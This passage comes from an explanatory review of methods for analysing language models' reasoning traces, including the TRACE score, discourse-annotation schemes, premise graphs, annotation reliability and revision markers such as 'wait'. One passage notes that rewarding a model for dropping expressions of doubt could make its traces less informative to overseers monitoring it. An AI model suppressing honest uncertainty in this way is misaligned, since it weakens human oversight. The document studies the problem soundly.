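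Transition coherence looks at the labels of neighbouring sentences:

transition coherence = ½ × ((good − bad) / all transitions + 1)

Good transitions include evidence followed by a claim, a claim followed by an evaluation, and monitoring followed by a claim. Bad transitions are successive expressions of doubt, such as monitoring followed by a qualifier. The rest are neutral. This part excludes unlabelled sentences.

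In the pens trace, step (1) would probably have no label. Step (2) is evidence, (3), (5) and (7) are claims, (4) is both monitoring and evidence, and (6) is an evaluation. State validity is then 5.5/7, since (1) scores 0 and (4) scores 1/2. Four of the seven transitions are good and none is bad, so both components come to 0.79. The table compares the original trace with two altered versions. The first only deletes the word "Wait". The second stops after the £6, adds the empty check "3 × 2 is 6", and gives £6 as the answer.

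| Version | State validity | Transition coherence | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answer £8 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Without "Wait", answer £8 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Mistake never noticed, answer £6 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The trace that leaves its mistake uncorrected scores higher than the one that corrects it. Kim and Yang acknowledge that the score measures structure, not truth, and give a real example of a wrong answer about oxygen chemistry that scored 0.86.

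Kim and Yang's example of the opposite problem is more troubling. A model correctly diagnosed schizophreniform disorder in a young man who had withdrawn from social life and come to believe that aliens were sending him messages through his television, but its trace scored only 0.42. The sentence naming the likely diagnosis got half marks because it contained "likely". The sentence ruling out a brief reactive psychosis, since nothing stressful had happened, got no marks because it was a rebuttal. Doctors make diagnoses by considering alternatives and eliminating them, yet Kim and Yang describe this reasoning as brittle. Toulmin included qualifiers and rebuttals because good arguments about uncertain matters need them, but the score, which is based on his labels, penalises both.

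### Better reasoning or easier questions

The main evidence for TRACE is that its scores correlate with accuracy. Kim and Yang collected 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks. Across the 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, compared with −0.15 for trace length. Some of the 0.74 may come from fitting the score to the data, because they tried many sets of good and bad transitions and chose the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy.

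A larger problem is that the correlation has two possible explanations. Models that build better arguments may answer more questions correctly, or hard questions may make every model hesitate more and get more answers wrong. Kim and Yang show that the correlation holds within each model, at 0.78 to 0.91 across the 39 benchmarks, so it does not merely reflect differences between models. But this result does not control for benchmark difficulty.

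Comparing the seven models on the same benchmarks separates the two explanations. The published averages give these correlations between models:

| Benchmark group | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.92 |
| MMLU (university subjects) | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 0.53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.32 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist subjects) | 0.29 |
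| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.05 |
| ARC (school science) | −0.16 |

The average is about 0.36, half the headline figure. With only seven models, each row is very uncertain, and only the GPQA result is unlikely to be due to chance. GSM8K and ARC are also poor tests because nearly all the models scored above 90%. Accuracy varied more on AIME. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy there, 92%, but its TRACE score of 0.581 was lower than the 0.623 of GPT-oss-20B, which got 65% right.

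So the correlation seems to come mostly from the difficulty of the questions. There may also be a weaker relationship between a model's score and its ability, most visible in science. Kim and Yang offer some further support, since correct answers scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher than incorrect ones in all six subject areas. But each area mixes easy and hard benchmarks, such as GSM8K and AIME in mathematics and logic, so difficulty could explain this result too. A better test would compare right and wrong attempts by the same model at the same question.

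The score's design makes the difficulty explanation more plausible. Hedging and monitoring automatically lower the score, and a model that is uncertain about a hard question will probably do more of both. If so, TRACE partly measures expressed confidence. It could still help pick out answers that deserve a second look, but it would be a bad way to rank models because it would favour an overconfident model over one that hedges when it should.

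Agreement with GPT-4.1 does little to validate the TRACE score. On pairs of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to mathematics prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the response with the higher TRACE score in 64% of cases. It preferred the one with the longer trace in only 37%, so choosing the shorter trace would have matched its preference about 63% of the time. The splitter's sentence counts also look wrong for these traces.

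### Using the score as a reward

The reinforcement learning experiment is better evidence that the score has some practical use. Kim and Yang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. One run rewarded correct answers and longer traces, and another added the TRACE score (accuracy in percent):

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 55.8 |
| Accuracy and length | 77.9 | 57.9 |
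| Accuracy, length and TRACE | 84.7 | 59.9 |

The gain of nearly 7 points on GSM8K is substantial, but the 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge, which the model had not trained on, could easily be noise. Kim and Yang believe that TRACE guided the model towards sounder reasoning. Alternatively, repeated doubts may hinder a small model, so that almost any reward for getting on with the problem would have helped. A training run that only penalised words such as "maybe" and "wait" would help distinguish these explanations.

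In early experiments with TRACE as the only reward, the model's traces shrank to a single claim with a little evidence. When the reward combined TRACE and length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning unrelated to the question. Adding an accuracy reward reduced both problems, but it may not preserve honest expressions of doubt, because a model can remove "probably" without changing its answer. A model tends to express doubt about its weaker steps, so training it not to could make it slightly more accurate while making its traces less informative to anyone monitoring it.

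### Grading only what can be wrong

Unit labels matter most when a program has to find mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that between 24% and 51% of the units that leading process reward models, such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, flagged as errors in reasoning traces were plans or reflections. A unit such as "Let me check that" makes no statement about the problem, so it can't contain an arithmetic error.

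The graders probably raise these false alarms because their developers did not train them to find errors in long traces, and the Qwen model can read only 4,096 tokens at a time. Almost every step in a short worked solution asserts something, so grading one rarely requires recognising a step that doesn't. The false alarms could do more harm if a developer used such a grader as a reward in training, because the model would receive a lower reward for announcing a check and might learn to stop doing so.

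Lee and colleagues say that plans and reflections, by definition, cannot be wrong, which is too strong. Under their guidelines, reflections include a model's remark that a certain law does not help to prove a result, and that remark may be false. A plan can also be bad. Some of the flagged units may therefore have deserved attention, but not as errors of logic.

Their own method grades only the units labelled as reasoning. They checked 153 of its reported errors by hand and judged 61% real, 19% partly real, and 20% false alarms. They did not check for errors the method had missed. The method also depends on correct labels, and since automatic labellers tend to mislabel reflections as reasoning, some comments will still be graded as steps in the solution.

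## Linking the units: trees, graphs and relation labels

Unit labels show what a step does, but not which earlier step it uses, checks or corrects. An analyst has to choose a structure for these links before drawing them, and the structures linguists designed for human text don't allow some of the links needed to describe a reasoning trace.

### Corrections that cross

The seven-link graph of the pens trace links (2) to (4), because "12 divided by 3 is 4" corrects "12 divided by 3 is 3". It has no link from (3) to (5), although the £8 in (5) replaces the £6 in (3). If we add that link, write the steps in a row and draw each link as an arch above them, the arch from (3) to (5) crosses the arch from (2) to (4). In general, the links a → c and b → d cross when a < b < c < d, and here 2 < 3 < 4 < 5. A projective tree allows no crossings, so it can include either of these links but not both.

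The problem grows with the length of the passage the model redoes. If a model takes ten mistaken steps and then redoes them in the same order, the link from each correction to the step it corrects crosses the other nine links, so a projective structure can keep only one of the ten.

RST can partly get around this because it joins stretches of text as well as single units. An annotator could join (2–3) to (4–5) and record that the second attempt replaces the first. But that link wouldn't show that only the division in (2) is wrong and that the multiplication in (3), 3 × 2 = 6, is correct.

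Lee and colleagues estimate that making the graphs in their dataset projective would require removing about 42.6% of the links. Enhanced RST could keep the removed links as additions to a main tree, but it would need about three additions for every four links in the tree. The additions would then make up much of the structure, whereas annotators of human text use them for exceptions.

The exact figure of 42.6% depends partly on the scheme. Lee and colleagues treat the question as a unit, so every step that uses a number from the question has a link back to the start. In the pens trace, the link that brings the £2 price to (3) crosses the link from (2) to (4). Lee and colleagues also do not explain how they chose which links to remove. If they allowed each unit only one incoming link, as a tree does, then some of the 42.6% comes from steps with several premises rather than from crossings.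 A different count would probably give the same basic result, because any model that redoes a chain of steps produces crossings.

SDRT allows a graph, but its right-frontier constraint, which limits where a new unit can attach, causes a similar problem. SDRT normally treats a result as coordinating, so once (3) attaches to (2) as its result, (4) can no longer attach to (2). It could attach to (3), but (4) does not correct an error in (3). An annotator could instead treat (3) as subordinate to (2), which keeps (2) open for (4). But attaching (4) to (2) closes (3), so (5) cannot attach to the £6 that it replaces.

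Nobody appears to have counted how often attachments in reasoning traces satisfy this constraint, as Afantenos and Asher did for human documents. One invented example can't show how common violations are, but a model that often returns to earlier steps would probably break the constraint more often than a news writer does.

### Fourteen labels in four groups

Lee and colleagues use a directed acyclic graph, which allows links to cross and lets a step have several premises. Because this structure restricts links less than a tree does, annotators need rules for choosing them, and a 2025 preview of the scheme gives two. First, the earlier units linked to a step must explain every pronoun and symbol in it, so that someone could judge the step by reading only those units. Second, if the trace makes the same statement several times, the annotator links to the one that the step's pronoun or symbol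 refers to, usually in the same paragraph. If the wording doesn't show which one that is, the annotator links to the earliest.

The full version adds that the set should be minimal, meaning that a reader who lost any one of the premises could no longer judge the step. Each link then has one of 14 labels:

| Group | Label | What the link joins |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Infer | A premise and what follows from it |
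| Reason | Execute | A plan and a step that carries it out |
| Reason | Restate | A statement and its repetition |
| Reason | Elaborate-fact | A general fact and a more specific one |
| Reason | Exemplify | An idea and an example of it |
| Plan | Proceed | A step and the plan it motivates |
| Plan | Verify | A result and a plan to check it |
| Plan | Decompose | A broad plan and one of its parts |
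| Plan | Backtrack | A plan and an alternative to it |
| Reflect | Positive | A statement and an approving comment |
| Reflect | Uncertain | A statement and an unsure comment |
| Reflect | Negative | A statement and a critical comment |
| Validate | Support | A statement and a later one that agrees with it |
| Validate | Attack | A statement and a later one that contradicts or corrects it |

The last two groups can look alike. If the model had written "That looks too low" after the £6, the link would be negative, because the comment expresses an attitude without offering another answer. The link from (3) to (5) is an attack, because £8 and £6 can't both be the price.

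Under the guidelines, a conclusion also links to every earlier conclusion about the same question. The final answer in (7) therefore has an attack link from (3) and a support link from (5). Support is meant for statements that the model derived independently, but (7) only repeats (5), so counting support links as evidence of checking will also count some repetition.

All links run forward in the text, so an attack link runs from the mistaken statement to its correction. Stab and Gurevych's attack links run the other way, from the objection to the claim it opposes. A researcher who merges the two kinds of data has to reverse the attack links in one of them.

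The second consequence concerns reasons that come after a claim, as in "The answer must be £8, since 12 divided by 3 is 4". A link from reason to claim would run backwards, which the guidelines avoid by keeping such a sentence as one unit. If the reason comes in a separate sentence, none of the 14 labels quite fits. So the links in these graphs run only forwards partly because of how models write and partly because of the annotation rules. This matters most for debating questions, where a model may well state its position first and defend it afterwards.

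### What each translation loses

Lee and colleagues compare their labels with the older schemes, and few match one to one. Their "infer" label covers cases that RST divides among five relations: background, cause, explanation, summary and condition. For example, RST would label "Because single pens cost 70p, 12 cost £8.40" a cause and "If single pens cost 70p, 12 cost £8.40" a condition. The newer scheme labels both "infer" and marks the second premise as an assumption in its unit label. Converting the links without keeping the unit labels would therefore make that assumption look like a fact.

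The graph loses other information entirely, including which of two linked units is the nucleus, so an analyst can't get a summary by deleting satellites. It also doesn't separate a cause from an explanation. Lee and colleagues argue that leaving out this distinction does no harm, because a judge would check the logic of either in the same way. That is a good reason when grading steps, but a weaker one when studying how models explain things.

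RST also has no relation for another kind of "infer", in which a model infers a general pattern from a single example. It has only one relation, evaluation, for the positive, uncertain and negative comments that Lee and colleagues distinguish. And because RST joins only neighbouring stretches of text, it can't link a result to a contradiction fifty steps later.

The hardest relation to express in PDTB is "proceed", the link between a step and the plan it motivates. PDTB defines relations through connectives, and no English connective is specific to this one. If a model writes "The question gives no price for one pen. I could work in groups of 3," an annotator could insert "so" between the sentences. "Now" or "then" would fit better between a result and a plan to move on to the next part of the problem. Because "so" also marks conclusions, a program could no longer tell a plan from a conclusion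 after the trace was converted to PDTB. PDTB also records unmarked relations only between adjacent sentences, so the link is lost if a result prompts a plan thirty steps later without a connective.

Argument mining uses "support" for both "infer" and the newer scheme's "support". The label may also cover a positive comment that gives a reason, such as "I think that's right, because the boiling point is typical". Merging the first two does the most harm. Suppose the model had also reached £8 by working out the price of one pen and multiplying by 12. An error in (4) would undermine (5), but an error in this second calculation would not, because (5) doesn't depend on it. An analyst could not tell from a single support label what a mistake affects. The plan labels have no counterpart in argument mining.

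### Premise links alone

Some researchers have tried much simpler structures. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, link each step only to its premises. They call the result a PARC, and Lee and colleagues took their rule about minimal premises from it. For a step s, the premises are a set P of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

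- A judge can verify s from P alone.
- If the judge loses any one member of P, s is no longer verifiable.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested two ways of finding P. In the first, a model reads the solution so far and lists all the premises of the next step. In the second, the model takes one pair of steps at a time and decides whether the earlier is a premise of the later. The second method takes more computation, since a trace of 456 units would need more than 100,000 decisions. It was also less accurate. On correct solutions to school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's recall rose from 94% to 99%, but its precision fell from 89% to 75%. The model tended to include the premises of premises, which a step relies on only indirectly.

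With the first method, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.90 on the school problems and 0.78 on competition problems. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well, with 0.89 and 0.81, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.76 and 0.63. These scores measure agreement with OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote the reference premises. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with o1-preview's premises in four. The solutions came from a small ordinary model, so they were much tidier than a reasoning trace.

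Premise links are useful for grading. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on steps in the school problems rose from 71% to 82% when it judged them from their premises instead of the whole solution. However, it wrongly found errors slightly more often in fully correct solutions, where its accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. The method needs a capable judge, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama became less accurate on the competition problems.

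In the pens trace, a PARC would link (2) to (3) and (4) to (5). It would not link (2) to (4), because the right division can be verified without the wrong one. The two attempts, one reaching £6 and the other £8, would be unconnected, with no sign that the second replaces the first. These links are enough for checking each step, but they can't show when the model abandoned one attempt for another.

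### Trees with a way back

Two other methods focus on points where the reasoning changes direction. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LCoT2Tree, a program that builds a tree from passages of a trace. It uses DeepSeek-V3 to summarise the trace as a numbered list of steps. It then splits the trace at expressions such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and uses the model again to match each passage to one or more steps. A further prompt classifies each passage, relative to the one before it, as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying.

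The program uses the numbers to build the tree. If a passage begins at a later step than the last node, the program adds it below that node. Otherwise, it goes back to the most recent node one level above the passage's starting step and begins a new branch. For the pens trace, the summary might be "1. Count the groups. 2. Multiply by the price." The passage before "Wait" covers both steps. The passage after it starts again at step 1, so it forms a second branch from the root.

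Unlike a PARC, this tree shows that the model started again, but it doesn't show that (4) corrects (2). The rule for attaching branches also doesn't depend on whether a passage uses anything from the node above it. A passage at step 3 goes under the latest node at step 2, even if it relies on an earlier attempt.

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records how partial solutions depend on each other separately from the order in which the model visits them, whereas other schemes combine the two. It arranges the partial solutions in a tree, where each one depends on its parent, and labels each jump between them as calculation, verification or backtracking. In the pens example, the tree has two branches, one from 3 groups to £6 and the other from 4 groups to £8. The model calculates along the first branch, backtracks to the start, calculates along the second and then verifies the £8.

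Links cross largely because a single graph has to record both what a step depends on and what it returns to. Listing the returns separately, as this scheme does, is a neat solution because the dependencies can stay in a tree. But each partial solution has only one parent, so a step that combines two earlier results can be linked to only one of them. The three jump labels also don't cover assumptions or comments expressing doubt.

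Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract these structures. On 82 traces about the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers, the extracted trees had an average similarity of 0.94 to the reference trees. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written these traces to match the reference trees, and people had then corrected them. Recovering a structure from text written to express it is easier than finding one in an ordinary trace. On real traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, human reviewers accepted about 80% of the extracted structures. The reviewers were checking finished structures, so this figure may also be too high.

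Lee and colleagues' scheme has a published measure of agreement between people who apply it independently, which neither tree scheme has. That is its main advantage, even for someone who needs only a few of its labels.

### How much models have in common

Lee and colleagues found that average trace length varied widely, from 29 units for Qwen2.5-32B on debating questions to 456 for QwQ-32B on AIME problems. But the average number of incoming links per unit, or how many other units it draws on, stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 for every combination of model and dataset. Some of this stability comes from the scheme, because its rule that premises must be minimal encourages low numbers.

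Each pattern of links is a triplet of two unit labels and the link label between them. The patterns in QwQ-32B's and DeepSeek-R1's traces were only 0.010 apart, compared with 0.083 for their ordinary counterparts. The patterns varied more with the type of question than with the model. In debating traces, the model often moved from one plan to the next as it listed arguments. Chains of inference were more common in mathematics, and in science a later conclusion more often confirmed an earlier one.

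Other results suggest larger differences. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of two models had produced a tree. It distinguished Grok 3 Mini from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output with 93% accuracy, compared with 61% using length alone. Zeng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini had similar accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions and jumped further between them, while a larger share of Grok 3 Mini's attempts succeeded.

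These findings are compatible. Jiang and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B's trees resembled those of the DeepSeek models more than Grok's, so the figure of 0.010 may come from an unusually similar pair. Even a small difference per link can make a trace recognisable when it contains hundreds of links. LCoT2Tree cuts passages at words like "Wait", so a model that seldom uses them will have a tree with fewer branches, and some of the 93% may reflect vocabulary. Lee, Queen and Zou found a similar mixture of shared operators and recognisable styles in the 12 models they studied.

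The open-weight reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied appear to use the same kinds of links in broadly similar proportions, but they may still search for an answer in different ways. A triplet covers only two units, so if the local steps are alike, counting triplets can't distinguish a model that tries ten approaches briefly from one that pursues two at length.

### How reliably a program draws the links

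All the large-scale results depend on links that language models drew. The starting point for judging those links is the human agreement, an alpha of 0.919 over 122,630 pairs of units. When links are rare, alpha is close to the proportion of links that two annotators share, so the many pairs that obviously had no link do not explain the high value. Suppose two people each link 20 pairs out of 1,000 and have 18 links in common. They agree about 99.6% of the pairs, but they would agree about 96% even if none of their links matched. Their alpha is 0.90, the same as the F1 between them.

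Lee and colleagues calculated the same measure for language models. The models received units that people had marked out and had to find and label the links:

| Annotator | F1 against human links | Alpha with human links |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.425 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.535 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.574 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.583 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.677 |
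| Another human | not reported | 0.919 |

The fair comparison is between 0.677 and 0.919. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but the best model in this test was far from replacing a trained annotator. Errors in unit labels make the links worse, because each type of unit can have only certain incoming links. For example, a program that mislabels "That looks too low" as reasoning can't give that unit a negative link.

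The higher F1 of 0.869 comes from the test in which a person only edited the model's links, so it measures whether the links are acceptable. Lee and colleagues expect a lower score when people annotate from scratch. An editor can easily delete a visible bad link, but finding a missing one means searching thousands of unlinked pairs, so missing links are more likely to go uncorrected. The edited sample also included debating questions, while the traces annotated from scratch came only from mathematics and science.

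Two people working separately rarely produced different graphs of the same trace, which suggests that a trace has few equally good graphs. It is therefore less likely that 0.646 underestimates the model by penalising good links that an editor would accept but would not have drawn. The model may also have lost points for not knowing conventions that the human annotators shared as co-authors. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, since the prompts included the definitions and examples.

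Counts of common patterns can still be reliable if these errors are random. Systematic errors are a greater concern, because a single annotating model may bias the labels on every trace in the same way and make different models look more alike. The much larger difference between the two ordinary models shows that this doesn't erase all variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro also repeatedly failed to process 289 of the 1,260 traces, so Lee and colleagues used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash for those. Those traces used more input than all the others together, so they probably included many of the longest. Some of the differences found between long and short traces may therefore be partly due to the change of annotator.

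The results for reflective comments depend partly on the annotator. When the Gemini models annotated the links in DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, 78% of the steps that received approving comments were correct, against 49% of those that received negative ones. With GPT-5.1 as the annotator, the figures were 79% and 63%. The order stayed the same but the difference fell by almost half, so readers can be more confident in the direction of such results than in their size.

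Missed links matter most when a finding depends on a long chain. If a program detects 65% of links and its misses are independent, it will recover a given four-link chain only 18% of the time. Many steps have more than one route to the answer, so they are cut off from it less often than this figure suggests. Still, a claim that a step plays no part in the answer is riskier than a claim that it does, because one missed link can make a step that contributed to the answer appear unconnected to it.

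Using smaller models as annotators makes these problems worse. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method that uses Llama-3.1-8B to choose a type and a strength from 0 to 10 for the link between every pair of steps. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a smaller Llama was much worse than a larger one at the simpler task of finding premises, and that judging pairs separately lowered GPT-4o's precision. The method also merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. The whole pens trace has fewer than 200 characters, so it would probably become a single unit with no links.

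### Parsers trained on human text

A more direct test of what carries over would be to run a discourse parser or argument mining system trained on human text, unchanged, on reasoning traces and compare its links with those marked by people. No published study appears to have done this. *Discourse Structure as an Interpretable Signal for Detecting Hallucinated Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) comes closest, using a collection of ambiguous patient complaints with diagnoses, reasoning traces and discourse trees to study unsupported or illogical diagnoses. But the collection, which the paper introduces, is synthetic, so it offers little evidence about how well a parser would work on a long trace from a reasoning model.

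Li, Wan and Sui (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, prompted Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose model, to divide explanations of logic questions into statements and pair each statement with its evidence. On the second of two test sets, its F1 was 0.47 for statements and 0.20 for statements paired with the right evidence. The low pairing score doesn't show that linking alone was hard, because the model was small and also had to find the units itself.

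Traces are not clearly harder to link than human conversation. Li and Carenini tested language models on STAC, a collection of chats between players of an online board game. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 0.63 for links, but only 0.33 when the relation label also had to be right. On traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.646 when both the link and the label had to be right. But Gemini is a stronger model and its prompts contained detailed definitions, so the comparison can't show that traces are easier.

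An unchanged RST parser could not produce crossing links and would have no label for a plan or a check, and such parsers are already unreliable on the longer spans of human documents. A PDTB parser might do better on neighbouring steps joined by "so" or "because", where its cause relation often matches "infer". Researchers could test this by scoring the parser only on "infer" links between neighbouring units in the 31 traces that Lee and colleagues annotated by hand.

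## What words such as "wait" and "but" signal in a trace

As the PDTB results showed, parsers of human text are much more accurate when a connective states the relation. Connectives are good cues because authors use them in much the same way. Readers would misunderstand an author who used "because" to mean "although". A parser can therefore learn what a connective means from one set of texts and apply it to another.

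Programs that analyse traces often rely on revision markers, which are words such as "wait" or "hmm" that appear to signal a second look at an earlier step. Jiang and colleagues' program, for example, starts a new passage at "Wait". Some researchers also treat the number of markers as evidence of ability. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) reports that a model trained with its method wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on a set of competition problems, compared with 60 for a baseline, and infers that the model can monitor its own reasoning. But a model can get a reward for correct answers even if its "wait" means something different from another model's, or means nothing.

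### Where "wait" comes from

During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, "wait" and similar words became several times more common. Many people concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reconsider its work. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, investigated whether reinforcement learning introduces the word in the first place. They counted it in solutions to mathematics problems from 120 models and, where they could, compared each model with the base model it came from. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The table shows three of the groups, counting a model as a user of "wait" if it wrote the word at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens:

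| Training | Models that use "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In the first group, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, though the models rarely wrote "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its base model scored badly partly because the prompt format didn't suit it, but a Mistral model also rose from 21.4% to 75.8% with almost no use of the word. The one exception in this group wrote "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the median for fine-tuned models.

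OLMo 3's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so researchers can track the word's use from stage to stage. The word was almost absent after pretraining, at 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens. Its rate jumped to 4.0 during mid-training, a later stage that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to about 13. But the rate didn't rise when Kou and colleagues ran one version of their own reinforcement learning recipe from the same base.

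They also trained a small Qwen model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens. The word also disappeared when they repeated the experiment with a higher length limit. This suggests that the cause was not just training favouring shorter traces, which was possible because many of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the original limit and earned no reward.

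Except for this experiment, the evidence about where the word comes from is observational, and it covers mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Still, it is strong enough to show that marker counts alone are not proof that training taught a model to reflect. For instance, if *Reflective Recovery*'s training examples contained more phrases like "I was wrong", the model could have learned the phrases without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

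Comparing models by how often they use these words can also mislead. Lee and colleagues found similar patterns of links in the traces of QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B, but QwQ-32B wrote "wait" 4.4 times per 1,000 tokens and GPT-oss-120B only 0.8 times at medium effort.

Even within one model, the use of "wait" can change during training. Kou and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 checkpoints on a problem that all three solved. The base checkpoint's trace contained "wait" 10 times, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final checkpoint's trace was of similar length but contained it 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which restates a correct value. The share of uses with a capital letter and a comma also fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, so a search for only "Wait," would miss most of the later ones.

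### The injected-error test

Kou and colleagues tested whether a model tends to write "wait" when something is wrong. They took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. In the pens example, the original would contain "12 divided by 3 is 4" and the copy "12 divided by 3 is 3". The model continued both versions, and a program recorded whether a marker appeared within the next two sentences.

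The hit rate is the proportion of flawed versions followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of correct versions followed by one. A model that wrote "wait" after everything would have a perfect hit rate, so the test combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, larger proportions are positive and smaller ones are negative. If markers are equally common after errors and correct steps, d′ is 0. A second measure, the criterion c, is lower for a model that writes markers more readily in both cases:

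c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

After reinforcement learning, OLMo 3 wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the flawed versions and 25.4% of the correct ones. z(0.737) is 0.63 and z(0.254) is −0.66, so d′ is 0.63 + 0.66 = 1.29. The criterion, c, is close to 0 because the two z values nearly cancel out. The table compares these results with the base model's, and "wait" with a longer list of markers. Its two approximate hit rates were calculated from the published d′ and c.

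| Marker and checkpoint | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait", after reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |
| Any marker, base | about 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any marker, after reinforcement learning | about 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |

The connection between "wait" and errors grew stronger as the word became more common, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would disappear. The model also wrote "wait" more often after correct steps. The longer list, which includes "but", "however", "actually" and "no", distinguished errors from correct steps less well than "wait" alone, probably because those words have so many other uses.

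Even when d′ is higher, most uses of "wait" can still follow correct steps. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 steps are wrong. At the final checkpoint's rates, "wait" would follow about 74 of the wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones, so only 24% of the markers would follow an error, slightly more than the 21% at the base model's rates. The share of errors among unmarked steps would fall from about 7% to 4%, so the absence of "wait" would be stronger evidence that a step is correct.

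These results don't hold consistently in other models. Two versions of OLMo 3 were trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. In the smaller one, d′ for any marker rose from 0.82 to 1.02, while in the larger one it fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.86.

The test also covers only arithmetic errors, and many failures contain none. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined failed solutions to word problems and found a false equation in only 32.9% of them. The most common failures were wrong plans carried out correctly and misread questions answered correctly. For example, a model might correctly multiply 12 pens by £2 to get £24 when the problem called for a different calculation. The injected-error test doesn't show whether "wait" would follow such a mistake. The injected errors also weren't the model's own. Whatever led a model to make a mistake may also stop it from detecting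 the mistake, so hit rates could be lower for its own errors.

### Counting revisions instead of words

An obvious alternative is to have a language model read each sentence and decide whether it revises something. Kou and colleagues tried this with two judges, after deleting any marker at the start of the sentence so that the judges couldn't rely on it. A panel of ten people with doctoral-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences from OLMo 3, some from the base and some from late in reinforcement learning. The table shows the estimated share of all sentences that were revisions:

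| Source of labels | Base | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

According to the panel, revisions became much more common. The Qwen judge's labels showed the opposite trend, although its agreement with the panel (kappa 0.64) wasn't much worse than the other judge's (0.71). The trend reversed because the Qwen judge labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions and roughly the right number later on. An overall agreement score can't show that errors are concentrated in one of the groups being compared.

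The human figures are also uncertain because they come from only 60 sentences, and the 95% interval for the 15.9% runs from 4% to 36%. The Qwen judge was small, and a current frontier model would probably do better. But a researcher reporting a trend should still check the judge separately on each model or checkpoint.

### Evidence that markers carry information

The best evidence from models' own mistakes concerns whole comments. As described earlier, Lee and colleagues found that steps were most often correct when the model commented on them approvingly and least often when it commented negatively. A language model judged the steps, so the warning about judges applies here. On the debating questions, models similarly tended to comment positively on stronger arguments and negatively on weaker ones. Those quality scores came from people, who had rated equivalent arguments for an existing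 collection.

A model's negative comments are useful for choosing which steps to inspect, but almost half of the steps that received them were correct. A program that deleted every criticised step would therefore remove many correct ones.

Individual words are also related to whether the final answer is right. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely a model was to begin a new paragraph with a given word. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% in traces with correct answers and 25.8% in traces with incorrect ones. "But" was also less likely in traces with correct answers (3.7% compared with 7.2%), while "Therefore" was more likely.

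The pattern depended more on a model's training than on its size. Versions trained the same way, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, had similar lists of words. QwQ-32B, which probably started from the same base model as the largest of them but was trained differently, had a different list. "Alternatively" was its strongest sign of a wrong answer, and "Wait" wasn't among the top five. Even "The" was a sign of a correct answer in one model and an incorrect one in the other.

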